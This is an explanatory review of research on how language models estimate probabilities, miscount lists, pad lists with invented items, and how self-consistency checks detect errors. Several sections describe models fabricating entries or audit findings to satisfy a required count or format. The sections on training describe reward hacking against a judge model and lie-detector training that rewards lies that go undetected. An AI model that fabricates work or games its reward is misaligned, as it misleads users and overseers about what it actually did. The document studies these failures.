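This pattern may arise simply because a model gives middling answers when it has little to go on, so it doesn't show that the models misread anything. Zhu and Griffiths prefer another explanation to noise, the Bayesian Sampler, in which a judge looks at a limited number of sample cases and combines them with a prior guess centered on 50%. With N samples and a prior of strength β, the expected answer is (NP + β)/(N + 2β). This matches the noise formula with d equal to β/(N + 2β), so both explanations predict the same averages. In an extreme case, a system that answers 50% to every question gives two parts a total of 100% and their whole only 50%.

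Newer models don't share a single pattern. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers questions with a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. They used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three, such as whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In separate requests, they asked whether a given label applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two did.

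The table compares the average answers with the noise formula. The value d = 0.14 is chosen to match Jev's result in the first row. Qwen's figures come from the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer.

| Combination of answers | Consistent value | Noise formula, d = 0.14 | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, added together | 1 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
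| "A or B" minus the sum of A and B | 0 | −0.14 | −0.137 | −0.041 |
| A plus "B or C" | 1 | 1 | 1.004 | 0.673 |
| A plus "not A" | 1 | 1 | 1.054 | 0.736 |
| "B or C" minus "not A" | 0 | 0 | −0.050 | −0.063 |

Like people, both models gave "A or B" less probability than the sum of its parts. Jev's averages also resemble the human pattern in that its three labels add up to more than 1, while a label and the explicit alternative add up to almost exactly 1. The noise formula fits the first three rows closely, but these rows are not independent tests because they share answers. The formula fits less well when the question contains "not".

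Qwen's answers don't fit the noise formula, which never gives a total below 1 for three exhaustive possibilities. Qwen's three labels add up to only 0.71. Its shortfall for "A or B" also has a different explanation from Jev's. Qwen gave too little probability to the single labels and even less to the combinations, so the parts still exceeded the whole.

The results also depend on how researchers obtain the probabilities. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen to write out its probabilities, a label and its negation added up to about 1.05 instead of 0.74. They did not ask about "A or B" in this format, so the shortfall of 0.041 may not hold for answers a user would see. They also turned off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning.

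Both models gave the two other labels a lower probability when they were named than when they were described as "not A". Support theory predicts the opposite, because naming the labels should bring more evidence to mind.

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) found that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was far more consistent than people. The researchers asked it the same questions that 553 Americans had answered before the 2020 election, about whether Trump or Biden would win particular states. When people gave probabilities for both candidates in one state, the total differed from 1 by 0.248 on average, compared with 0.00004 for GPT-5. For the four possible results in a pair of states, the average difference was 1.25 for people and 0.001 for GPT-5.

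The human figure of 1.25 is also hard to explain with the simplest noise model. A total can't be more than 1 too low, so a miss that large means many people's totals were far too high. But even if people misread half their memories, the formula would give an average total of only 2 for four results, an excess of 1.

GPT-5's consistency may be partly due to the setup. Its context included its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single states came first. If it had already given Trump's chance of winning Ohio, it could have subtracted that figure from 100 to get Biden's. It was less consistent on other questions. In 18.8% of its judgments about two events both happening, it gave the combination a higher probability than at least one of the events alone, although a combination can't be more likely than either event. People did so in 58.5% of their judgments.

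When each question is sent in a separate request, the model can't see its earlier answers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used separate requests to ask four models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 26B, for the probability of each of three options, exactly one of which was true. The probabilities added up to 100.3% on average, so these models showed almost none of the excess seen in people. The total was 101.1% when the models were asked for all three probabilities at once, and 102.6% when they were also told to make the probabilities total 100%.

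These averages hide errors in individual answers. Rescaling each set of separate answers to total 100% reduced their average error from 8.44 to 6.96 percentage points, so some sets must not have added up to 100% before. Some totals must have been too high and others too low. A user comparing one total with one breakdown could still find a large mismatch, but couldn't predict its direction from the average.

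In another experiment, Jhang compared asking for the probabilities of events separately and asking for them together. Asking separately raised the probability given to two events both happening, relative to one of them alone, by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points in GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sonnet and one of the Gemini settings still correctly gave the combination a lower probability on average. So asking separately makes answers somewhat less consistent, but doesn't necessarily produce the human error of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

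Asking a model for more figures doesn't reliably improve its estimates either. The same four models that answered the three-option questions were off by an average of 5.05 percentage points when they gave a single estimate on probability problems with a calculable answer. The error rose to 10.51 points when Jhang asked for several candidate answers with weights, and fell to 0.76 points when he asked for the arithmetic step by step. Breaking a problem down helped when the steps led to the answer, much as it helped the students who estimated tobacco production from quantities they knew more about.

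In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability, from 0 to 100, they associated with various words. The figures for "improbable" and "probable" added up to 91.25 on average, and those for "unlikely" and "likely" to 95.71. In the human benchmark, the totals were 84 and 85. The paper calls these shortfalls from 100 "sub-additivity", but they are the opposite of parts that exceed a whole. They also concern the meanings of words, and "likely" and "unlikely" don't have to divide the scale exactly. The results show that models resemble people in how they use these words, but they aren't evidence that models share the human pattern in estimation, and they don't help explain a renovation budget whose items exceed its stated total.

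None of these experiments asked a model for a total quantity and then for the amounts that make it up, so their results may not apply to budgets or phone calls. Still, they give little reason to expect a current model's parts to exceed its whole by a predictable amount. A person's excess may be ordinary subadditivity, but explaining a model's excess the same way requires evidence about that model and how the user asked. The explanation is weakest when the parts are already in the conversation, because the model can then add them instead of estimating, and a wrong total may be a miscount.

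## When a model miscounts a list

A model can list every item correctly and still give the wrong total. For example, GPT-6.1 listed every shape in an image correctly but miscounted them. In such cases the model has invented no items, and the only difficulty is recognizing the miscount.

Models have made such errors for years. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, gave GPT-4 lists that repeated two words, such as "mango" and "peach", and asked how many times one of them appeared. GPT-4 was right in 89% of 500 trials with lists of ten words, but in only 12.6% with lists of 40. It tended to undercount. In the 40-word lists, the word appeared 20.6 times on average, and GPT-4's answers averaged 18.5.

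Details that wouldn't matter to a person changed the results. With 20 words in the list, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 76.2% when the list came before the question instead of after it. Accuracy fell to 29.6% when "airedale" and "aspidistra" replaced the fruit.

### Patterns in the wrong answers

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* compared seven open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. Each model received the same 1,300 prompts and had to reply to each with only the number of items in a bracketed list. The lists had 3 to 15 items and were of five kinds: common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from several languages, and random strings of letters and digits.

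The models made different mistakes. Two Qwen 2.5 models, a reasoning model built on Qwen, and Google's Gemma 2 27B did much better on lists with an even number of items, and often gave a nearby even number for odd ones. Llama 3.1 70B undercounted, and 99% of its wrong answers for common words were too low. OLMo 2 32B gave a few numbers in the middle of the range too often, and a quarter of its wrong answers were 11.

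Models in the same family don't always share these patterns. The smaller Gemma 2 9B lacks the larger model's tendency toward even numbers, so a user can't identify a miscount just from the model's brand and the size of the gap between its total and its list.

Models process text in tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. All seven models counted random strings more accurately than common words, although the strings took about four times as many tokens. The usual explanations for counting errors concern the input, including the possibility that items split into many tokens are harder to count. The extra tokens clearly didn't make these lists harder, but the strings may have been easier because they look less alike.

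### The right number inside the model

The researchers used linear probes to test whether the models had lost track of the items. A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to predict a quantity, here the true length of the list, from a model's internal activity. When the models answered wrongly, the probes still gave the right number 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Probes fitted to shuffled answers were right only about 7% of the time.

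The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 32B on lists of common words.

| Items in the list | Model's answer correct | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 93% |
| 11 | 5% | 85% |
| 12 | 75% | 75% |
| 13 | 25% | 85% |
| 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 93% |

A model processes its input through a series of layers. In the sampled errors from three models, the middle layers favored the correct final digit, and the later layers replaced it with the wrong one. These errors therefore seem to arise late, when the model turns what it has processed into an answer.

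Nothing here suggests that a model that counts 12 items in a list of 11 has the intent that a lie requires. It gains nothing by answering 12. The Qwen models already handled even numbers better before the training that turns a model into a chat assistant, although that training widened the difference. When the researchers had three of the models list the items before giving the number, all three were right at least 97% of the time on lists of 10 to 15 items.

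It also isn't clear that the model uses the number that a probe can read. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested this by asking six open-weight models to count identical items. A probe could read the count, but altering that signal just before the model answered didn't change the answer. Altering it earlier, across the items, did shift the answer in three of the six models.

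A probe might also detect the length of the text instead of a count. In the examples in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, each common word is a single token, so length and count are the same. Dai and Fan's results make this less worrying, because they mixed the items to be counted with other items and could still read the count separately from the total length.

These miscounts are honest errors, but a lie detector would have flagged most of them if it called an answer a lie whenever the answer was false and a probe could read the truth inside the model.

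### What the model is counting

*Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) tests whether the type of item in a list affects how accurately a model counts it. Four models counted lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols. The lists had between 7 and about 650 items, with no duplicates and a clear separator between items.

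OpenAI's o3 was 41 percentage points more accurate on the easiest type than on the hardest. The difference was 24 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. The researchers used only 20 lists for each type and length range, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The models could usually separate one item from the next. All of them except o3 did much better at copying out the list with a tag around each item than at counting the items. The same model may therefore give a user an accurate list and a wrong total, and the total may be worse for chemicals than for cities.

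More than half of each model's wrong totals were multiples of ten. A round total can therefore come from miscounting a list in the model's context, as well as from estimating without a list.

### Counting objects in pictures

When the items are in a picture, a model has to find them as well as count them. In *Quantity Matters*, Zhang, Zhang and Wan (2024) asked four vision-language models, which take both images and text, how many objects of a given kind appeared in photographs. The models were off by roughly two on average over about 20,000 questions, few of which had answers of ten or more.

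The researchers then gave each model its own number back and asked whether it was correct. Three models rejected their own answers 16.5% of the time on average. The fourth, InstructBLIP, rejected only 5%, but it said yes to almost any number, so its agreement meant little.

The models did worse when asked which of two kinds of object there were more of. Their answers agreed with the counts they had given separately only 32% of the time, about as often as random answers would have. They contradicted themselves because they counted badly, and there is no sign that they were hiding a better count.

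Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, came closer to comparing a total with a list. They had nine newer models put a numbered tag on each object in a picture and then state how many objects there were. The tags serve as the list, and the researchers knew where every object was.

The stated total equaled the number of tags in 37% of runs for Grok 4.5 and in 95% for Qwen3-VL-8B, with the other models in between. Qwen3-VL-8B's totals usually matched because it counted its own tags correctly, even though it left 47% of the objects untagged and placed 45 tags on empty space for every 100 objects.

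When the total and the tags disagreed, the total was closer to the truth 83% of the time. This is partly because the models were instructed to leave misplaced and duplicate tags out of the total, so a mismatch could mean that the model had detected a mistake in its own tags. With text, by contrast, the list is often right and the total wrong.

In another test, the software secretly removed one correct tag before showing the picture to the model again. Gemini 3.7 Flash usually tagged the object again. In 84% of runs, its final total matched the tags visible in the picture, not the number it had originally placed. This supports the first premise of the check, that a total and a list can share a source, at least for models that place their tags accurately. GPT-5 mini placed tags much less accurately, and its total matched the visible tags in only 65% of runs.

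### Newer models, reasoning and long lists

Counting short lists of words is no longer much of a problem for language models. *The Position Curse* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models on lists of up to 20 items. The model with 2 billion parameters, a measure of size, counted correctly 78% of the time, the 4-billion model 96%, and the 9-billion model 100%. Qwen 2.5's bias toward even numbers is therefore a poor guide to how well a current model will count a dozen novels.

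Models still miscount longer lists. Dai and Fan gave 205 models a string of one repeated letter and asked them to count the letters without tools. They measured the length up to which each model was right more often than not. The median was 50 letters and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and its smaller Claude Sonnet 5 reached 92.

Turning reasoning on made little difference overall. Among 77 models that could work with or without it, some improved and others got worse, and the median change was zero. Reasoning typically used more than 200 times as much text.

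Identical letters are unusually hard to count because a model can't mark its place. If it writes "50 so far", nothing in the text shows which letter was the fiftieth. File names and book titles are all different, so a model can number them as it goes, but it may not do so unless asked. Ríos-García and colleagues found that raising o3's reasoning effort did not make it more accurate on their lists of distinct items.

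A high limit doesn't guarantee a correct count below it. In nearly all of Dai and Fan's measurements, the model made an isolated mistake before it began to fail regularly. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes a stricter measure, the zero-error horizon, the largest size up to which a model solves every problem of a given kind. Anyone who treats every mismatch as suspicious needs this stricter measure, because a single mistake is enough to produce a mismatch.

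The errors can also be large. Once Gemini 3.7 Flash began to fail, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. An ordinary miscount can produce a total of 300 beside a list of 400, though a user who saw that gap might well suspect the model of making something up.

### Leaving the counting to software

A short program can count a list of any length exactly, so software should do the counting. The program should run every time, not only when the model calls it.

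Ríos-García and colleagues ran a test that resembles checking a model's totals against its lists. They gave models a list and a tool for running Python code, and asked them to submit the items with a count. They warned the models that the receiving system would compare the count with the length of the submitted list. The models did better than they had without tools, but they still made mistakes that a single line of code would have prevented, and their accuracy varied even more with the type of item.

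The researchers modeled this test on real systems that use a stated length to detect incomplete submissions. If the model counts the items itself, a mismatch may mean that items are missing or that the model miscounted. If a program counts the original list before the model handles it, a mismatch points to a problem with the submitted list.

The program also needs an accurate list to count. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a long sequence into a tool call, both copied it perfectly up to a few hundred items and then began to make errors. A program that counted such a copy would give an exact count of a list that contains errors. It is safer for the program to read the original document, or the agent's log, than a version the model has retyped.

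Counting with software removes mismatches that arise after the model has written its list. If a model names 15 novels and then says there are 14, the program's count replaces the 14. Software also catches mistakes by a user who counts by hand. Either error would otherwise cause a false alarm about the model's honesty.

Counting the list with a program is less helpful when the model gave the total first. If a model gives a total of 12 novels and later names 15, a program can confirm that there are 15 titles but can't show where the 12 came from. The model may have recalled a figure from a biography, counted only some of the books or guessed. Asking for the list first and having a program compute the total avoids this mismatch, but leaves the user with no separate total to compare with the list.

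The program can't verify the entries, either. It counts an invented title like any other and can't detect that a real one is missing. It counts *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *1984* as two books unless someone marks them as the same novel.

If the items are in a document or a log, the program can also count them there and show whether the total or the list is wrong. Even then, a wrong total may be either a miscount or a number the model made up.

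## Invented items that agree with the total

A model that runs out of real items can invent plausible ones until its list matches its total. The user then sees a total of 12 novels and a list of 12 titles, and the match looks like confirmation. This contradicts the check's second premise, that a model without real knowledge will give a total and a list that disagree.

### How a list comes to fit a number

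Suppose a model has told a user that a novelist wrote 12 novels, but it has learned only nine of the titles. When the user asks for a list, the model generates each title based on the whole conversation so far, including that total. After the ninth title, it could stop and contradict the total, correct the total, or continue the list with an invented title that sounds like the novelist's other books. If it invents three titles, the list will match the total.

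*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that two older models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The models apparently made claims they would otherwise have rejected, to fit an answer they had already given.

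The closest test of whether models fit a list to a given number comes from proofreading. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) asked six models to list the grammatical errors in 123 short passages by learners of English, then state how many they had found. In one version of the prompt, Yang told the models that the passage contained two more errors than it did, and in another, two fewer. The reported counts differed between these versions by 3.28 to 3.74 errors for GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those four models repeated the inflated number exactly in at least 93% of their answers. The counts from two Gemini models barely changed, but these models reported too few errors regardless of the prompt.

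In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt gave the number as six, it listed six by adding five false ones, including spaces before punctuation that weren't in the text. A given number could also shorten the list. In another passage, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 errors without a number and two when the prompt gave the number as two. Supplying the correct number made the counts much more accurate but hardly improved the corrections.

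In Yang's experiment, the user supplied the number and stated it as a fact. A model may follow a user's number more closely than its own, so the effect could be smaller when the model produces the total.

Recent models often don't adjust their lists to match their totals when they count things in images. When Shi and colleagues asked for counts of shapes first and a list afterwards, the lists from GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 contradicted the counts, and the counting error was 76% smaller in GPT-6.1's lists and 78% smaller in Sonnet's. But these models had all the shapes in front of them, while a model recalling a novelist's books may have no more titles to list after the ninth.

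### Asking for more items than exist

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, studied what models do when they run out of correct answers. They gave models the beginning of a list that nobody could complete truthfully, such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings" followed by the number 1, when the rings have only five colors. The main set had 95 such questions, none with more than 15 correct answers.

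Weaker models mostly repeated items they had already given. Models with more parameters, more training text or training to follow instructions repeated themselves less and invented more. When a question asked about something that doesn't exist, such as a fictitious manga artist, invented items accounted for about 15% of the answers from Pythia models with under a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones.

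This shift from repeating items to inventing them makes the check less effective. A program that ignores duplicates would count only five colors in a 25-item list that repeats the same five, but it would count every invented color. The models in the experiment are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are out of date.

Within a single list, the models almost always gave correct items first, then invented ones, then repeats. If current models follow the same order, a user with time to look up only a few titles should start at the end of the list.

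Removing the number 25 from the prompt didn't stop models from inventing items, so a target number isn't the only cause. Ivgi and colleagues also told some models to list only facts they were sure of and then stop, and showed others examples of stopping. Pythia and OLMo models still invented many items. Llama models stopped more often, but the larger ones invented more than the smaller ones.

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked models for more items than existed, such as two continents with a V in their names, and told the models to reply "no response" if they couldn't answer. GPT-4 gave a list anyway 39% of the time, and on average 65% of the items in those lists were wrong. Another task used the same order as the check, asking for a number first and then every item. On average, 63% of the items GPT-4 listed in that task were wrong, but the researchers didn't report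 how often the number matched the list.

### Requests with a fixed number of items

Software often asks models for lists through a template that sets a minimum length. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, tested eight open-weight models on real documents with fewer items than the minimum. In one case, an email contained one request, but the template required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request along with a sentence that asked for nothing and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

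Without a minimum, 34.5% of the lists were too long. Stating a minimum of three or five entries in the template, without enforcing it in the software, raised that share to 55.4%. The share of lists with exactly the stated number of entries rose from 5.6% to 35.5%.

Most of the extra entries were real text from the document but didn't answer the question. An agent could pad a list of files in the same way, by naming files that exist but that it never opened. Checking that each file exists would not reveal this.

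Telling a model that its list was too short made padding more common. When a list was too short, Barali and Paudel sent it back once with an error message restating the minimum. Of the lists they sent back to Qwen3.5-9B, 10.0% had too many items before the message and 69.0% did afterwards. For Kimi K3, the share rose from 14.0% to 78.3%. A user who writes "you said 12 but named nine" sends a similar message and may get three invented titles in reply.

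Step-by-step reasoning didn't prevent padding either. A search for certain phrases found that the reasoning had mentioned the shortage in 88% to 89% of Qwen3.5-9B's padded answers. Confabulation describes those cases poorly, because the model had already produced text acknowledging the shortage. But the template required the extra entries, so they aren't clearly lies.

Adding a line that allowed shorter lists removed the effect on average. It also raised the share of real items the models left out, from 17.0% to 24.3%.

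Closed models may pad less, and they differ from one another. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed models a social media post with the number of replies but none of their text, and asked what people were saying. GPT-5.5 made something up in only one of 40 trials when it answered in prose, but in all 40 when it had to fill in a form with required fields. In a second task, about an untranscribed customer call, it invented entries for a list with a minimum length in only three of 20 trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the form about the replies in all 40 trials and explained why, although it often invented reactions when it answered in prose.

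### Invented findings in the right format

In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They then asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

The model found three of six errors when it received one paper at a time and 18 of 30, or 60%, in two small batches. In the large-batch condition it found four of 144, or 2.8%. It never reported a problem and returned a table in the requested format, with page numbers, supposed quotations and reasons for each finding. The findings included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", which appear in none of the papers but resemble the absurd phrases the researchers had planted.

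The study used one model and ran each condition once. Batch size probably doesn't explain the collapse, because the "large" condition consisted of six batches of eight papers, and the model had found 15 of the 21 errors in an earlier batch of seven.

The model also had to fetch every paper through a link, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that it may have failed to retrieve some of them and so reported on papers it had never seen. One answer suggests that it had at least partial access, because it gave "disco dance" where the researchers had planted "volcano dance". Either way, the model presented invented findings instead of reporting that it couldn't do the work.

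Counting these findings would do little to expose them, because a model can invent any number of them. Searching the papers for the quoted phrases would work much better, but it would catch only invented text. In Barali and Paudel's tests, models were given a minimum number of entries to produce, and 46.6% of the extra entries that resulted passed a check that the text appeared in the document.

### Why training can reward a guess

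Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that some invention starts in the first stage of training, when a model learns from text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

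Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who train models to do well on such tests may therefore be training them to guess.

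The same incentive to guess applies to lists. Suppose a novelist wrote 12 books and a model can correctly name nine. If the grader accepts only a complete list, nine titles score zero, so adding three guesses can't lower the score. Guesses also can't lower the score if the grader gives a point for each correct title and ignores wrong ones. Stopping at nine is the better strategy only if the grader deducts enough for wrong titles.

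Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering. If that threshold is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and the expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, so the model should answer "I don't know."

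Their argument is based on mathematics and a review of tests. It explains why training could encourage guessing, but doesn't measure how much current models invent because of this incentive.

### What happens when training rewards agreement

A developer could try to eliminate mismatches by rewarding a model whenever its total equals the length of its list. The model could earn that reward by learning which books each author wrote, but it could also add invented titles, leave out real ones, or say that every author wrote one novel and name one.

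Rewarding other kinds of agreement has led to similar problems. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training a model so that its stated rules predict its behavior. If the model states that it will refuse a request but then complies, training can remove the inconsistency by making it refuse or by loosening the rule. Similarly, a model can make its total and list agree by changing either one, and neither change has to make its answer more accurate.

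*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model for giving the most common answer among its own attempts drives it toward always giving the answer that was most likely at the start, whether or not that answer is correct. If a model initially answers "12 novels" slightly more often than "15", it ends up always answering 12.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports an extreme case of this. A small Qwen model, rewarded for consistent answers to 64 ten-option multiple-choice questions, mostly settled on the same letter for all of them.

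Rewarding consistent reasoning can still improve answers, as *CLARity* (2025) reports using another model as the judge. But very small judge models miss inconsistencies, and somewhat larger ones may lack the knowledge to tell real reasoning from a plausible shortcut.

The reward can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a judge model determined the reward by evaluating answers without a key of correct ones. After long training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward continued to rise, because the model being trained had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge approved. Including correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the drop in accuracy.

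Training with a lie detector has a related weakness because it can reward undetected lies as well as true answers. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training, in which the detector helps decide which answers a model should learn to prefer. The outcome depends on how accurate the detector is and how closely its training data resemble the answers it judges. A check that compares only totals and lists would miss every invented list of the right length, so using it as a reward could teach a model to pad its lists with invented items.

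### When the numbers match

In an ordinary chat, a matching total and list show that the model has avoided one contradiction. They don't show that the items exist, that the list is complete or that the total came from real knowledge. If an author wrote 12 novels, a list of nine real titles and three invented ones would match the total just as well as a list of all 12.

A match between the total and the list means more when the model could not adjust one to fit the other, for instance because it gave them in separate sessions. Even then, both could repeat the same mistake from the training data. If the model wrote the list first and then counted the items, the match shows only that it counted correctly.

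If models that invent items usually reach their totals, a short list may come from a model that stopped when it ran out of titles. A model that gives a total of 12 novels but names only nine may still have invented the total, but it has at least not made up three more titles to support it.

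## Asking the same question several times

A list padded with invented titles can match its total, but the model may not invent the same titles when asked again. In a self-consistency check, a user asks a model the same question several times and treats disagreement between the answers as a sign of error. Researchers have tested checks of this kind far more thoroughly than any comparison of totals with lists.

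A model's answers vary because the software usually picks each token partly at random, using probabilities the model assigns. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", the word "footballer" is likely to get a high probability, because Messi probably appears often in the training data. After "John Smith is a", many occupations are about equally likely, so the answer may change from one attempt to the next.

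### Comparing a passage with 20 others

Manakul and his coauthors had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. They then used the same prompt to generate 20 more passages on each subject, with more randomness. They used another model to check whether each new passage supported each sentence in the original. A sentence unsupported by 15 of the 20 passages would score 0.75, and a higher score meant the sentence was more likely to be false.

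Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The method scored 93.42 out of 100 at picking out those sentences, compared with 72.96 for random scoring, which did well because most of the sentences contained errors. The method did much less well at finding entirely false sentences in passages that also contained some truth, scoring 53.19 compared with 29.72 for random scoring. That 53.19 rose to 65.26 when the judge was given the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the 20 samples, so repeated answers were only a partial substitute for an outside source.

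Most of the benefit came from the first few samples. With four samples instead of 20, the correlation between the method's scores for whole passages and the human ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

### Semantic entropy

Two answers can use different words and still agree. "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, but a program that compares the exact text would count them as different. Farquhar and his coauthors designed semantic entropy to measure disagreement in meaning instead. It has three steps:

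1. Ask the model the same question several times. They used ten answers for most of their tests.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgment.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread.

In the simplest version, *p* is the share of answers in a group, and the entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all the groups. Suppose a user asks ten times how many novels an author wrote, and five answers mean 12, three mean 15 and two mean 14. The entropy is:

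−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. A score of 1.03 is close to 1.10, the highest possible for three groups, so this model's total is unstable.

The score doesn't show which total is right. The author may have written 15 novels, although only three answers gave that number. It also doesn't reflect how far apart the numbers are. Answers of 12, 13 and 14 split in the same proportions would also score 1.03, and so would answers of 12, 40 and 90. Anyone using semantic entropy on totals should look at the numbers as well.

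Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Their score was the chance that the method would rate a randomly chosen wrong answer as less certain than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording. The models were early ones, such as Llama 2, so these figures are a historical baseline.

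The grouping step can also cause false alarms. The researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service, and some answers gave only the year, 1998, while others gave 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. Rounded totals could cause the same problem, since a strict comparison would separate "about 40" from "38".

### Checking only the key facts

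Repeating a whole answer 20 times is slow, and most of the text may not matter. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that rechecks only the main facts. Software picks out names, dates and numbers in the answer, and a small model writes a question about each. The main model answers these questions with little randomness, and a judge model compares the new answers with the original text. A further step uses token probabilities to flag facts that the main model regenerated with low confidence.

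In one example, a model writes that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked for the years again, it answers 1978, 1986 and 2022, which exposes the mistake. Comparing a total with the list would not have caught it, because both lists contain three years.

On one set of questions, the method needed an average of 3.8 calls to a model, while the best version of SelfCheckGPT used 20. With Llama 3.1, the method took 9.5 seconds, compared with 13.4 for SelfCheckGPT. But across eight combinations of models and datasets, its accuracy was higher than that of the same version of SelfCheckGPT in three, equal in one and lower in four.

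Choosing the key facts may not matter much. When Gupta and colleagues asked about randomly chosen words instead of names and numbers, the scores barely changed. The method also needs token probabilities, which some companies don't provide for their models.

### Unstable answers that are not inventions

A self-consistency check assumes that a model gives steady answers about things it knows, but models can contradict themselves even about things they have learned. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to compare items two at a time, for instance by which came first. If a model answers that A came before B, B before C and C before A, no timeline can fit all three answers. The researchers arranged the items in an order that fitted most of a model's answers, then counted the answers that contradicted that order.

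DeepSeek-R1 had inconsistency scores of 1% to 10% on three sets of 20 items to be ordered by date. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 4% to 15%, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B scored 24% to 27%. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Some of the contradictions arose because models mishandled numbers. Many made mistakes when comparing negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°, which a model can do even if it knows where both places are. Lin and colleagues also point out that a model could be consistent but wrong, for example by always placing every country at the North Pole.

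Changes in the prompt that shouldn't matter can also change the answer. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) use the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where different versions of a prompt produce about the same overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. They tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions. For Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they only shuffled the options.

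Llama 2 13B Chat answered about 35% of Med-HALT questions correctly, and its accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point when the options were rearranged. But its answer changed at least once on 61% of the questions. The largest models from four other families changed their answers on 50% to 56% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct, the newest model tested, changed its answers on only 31%, although its accuracy was almost the same as Llama 2's.

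These percentages use a strict measure, because a single different answer makes a question count as unstable. The researchers also calculated how often two randomly chosen versions of a prompt produced the same answer, and called a question stable if that happened at least 80% of the time. In the example of ten totals split 5, 3 and 2, two of them picked at random would match only 31% of the time.

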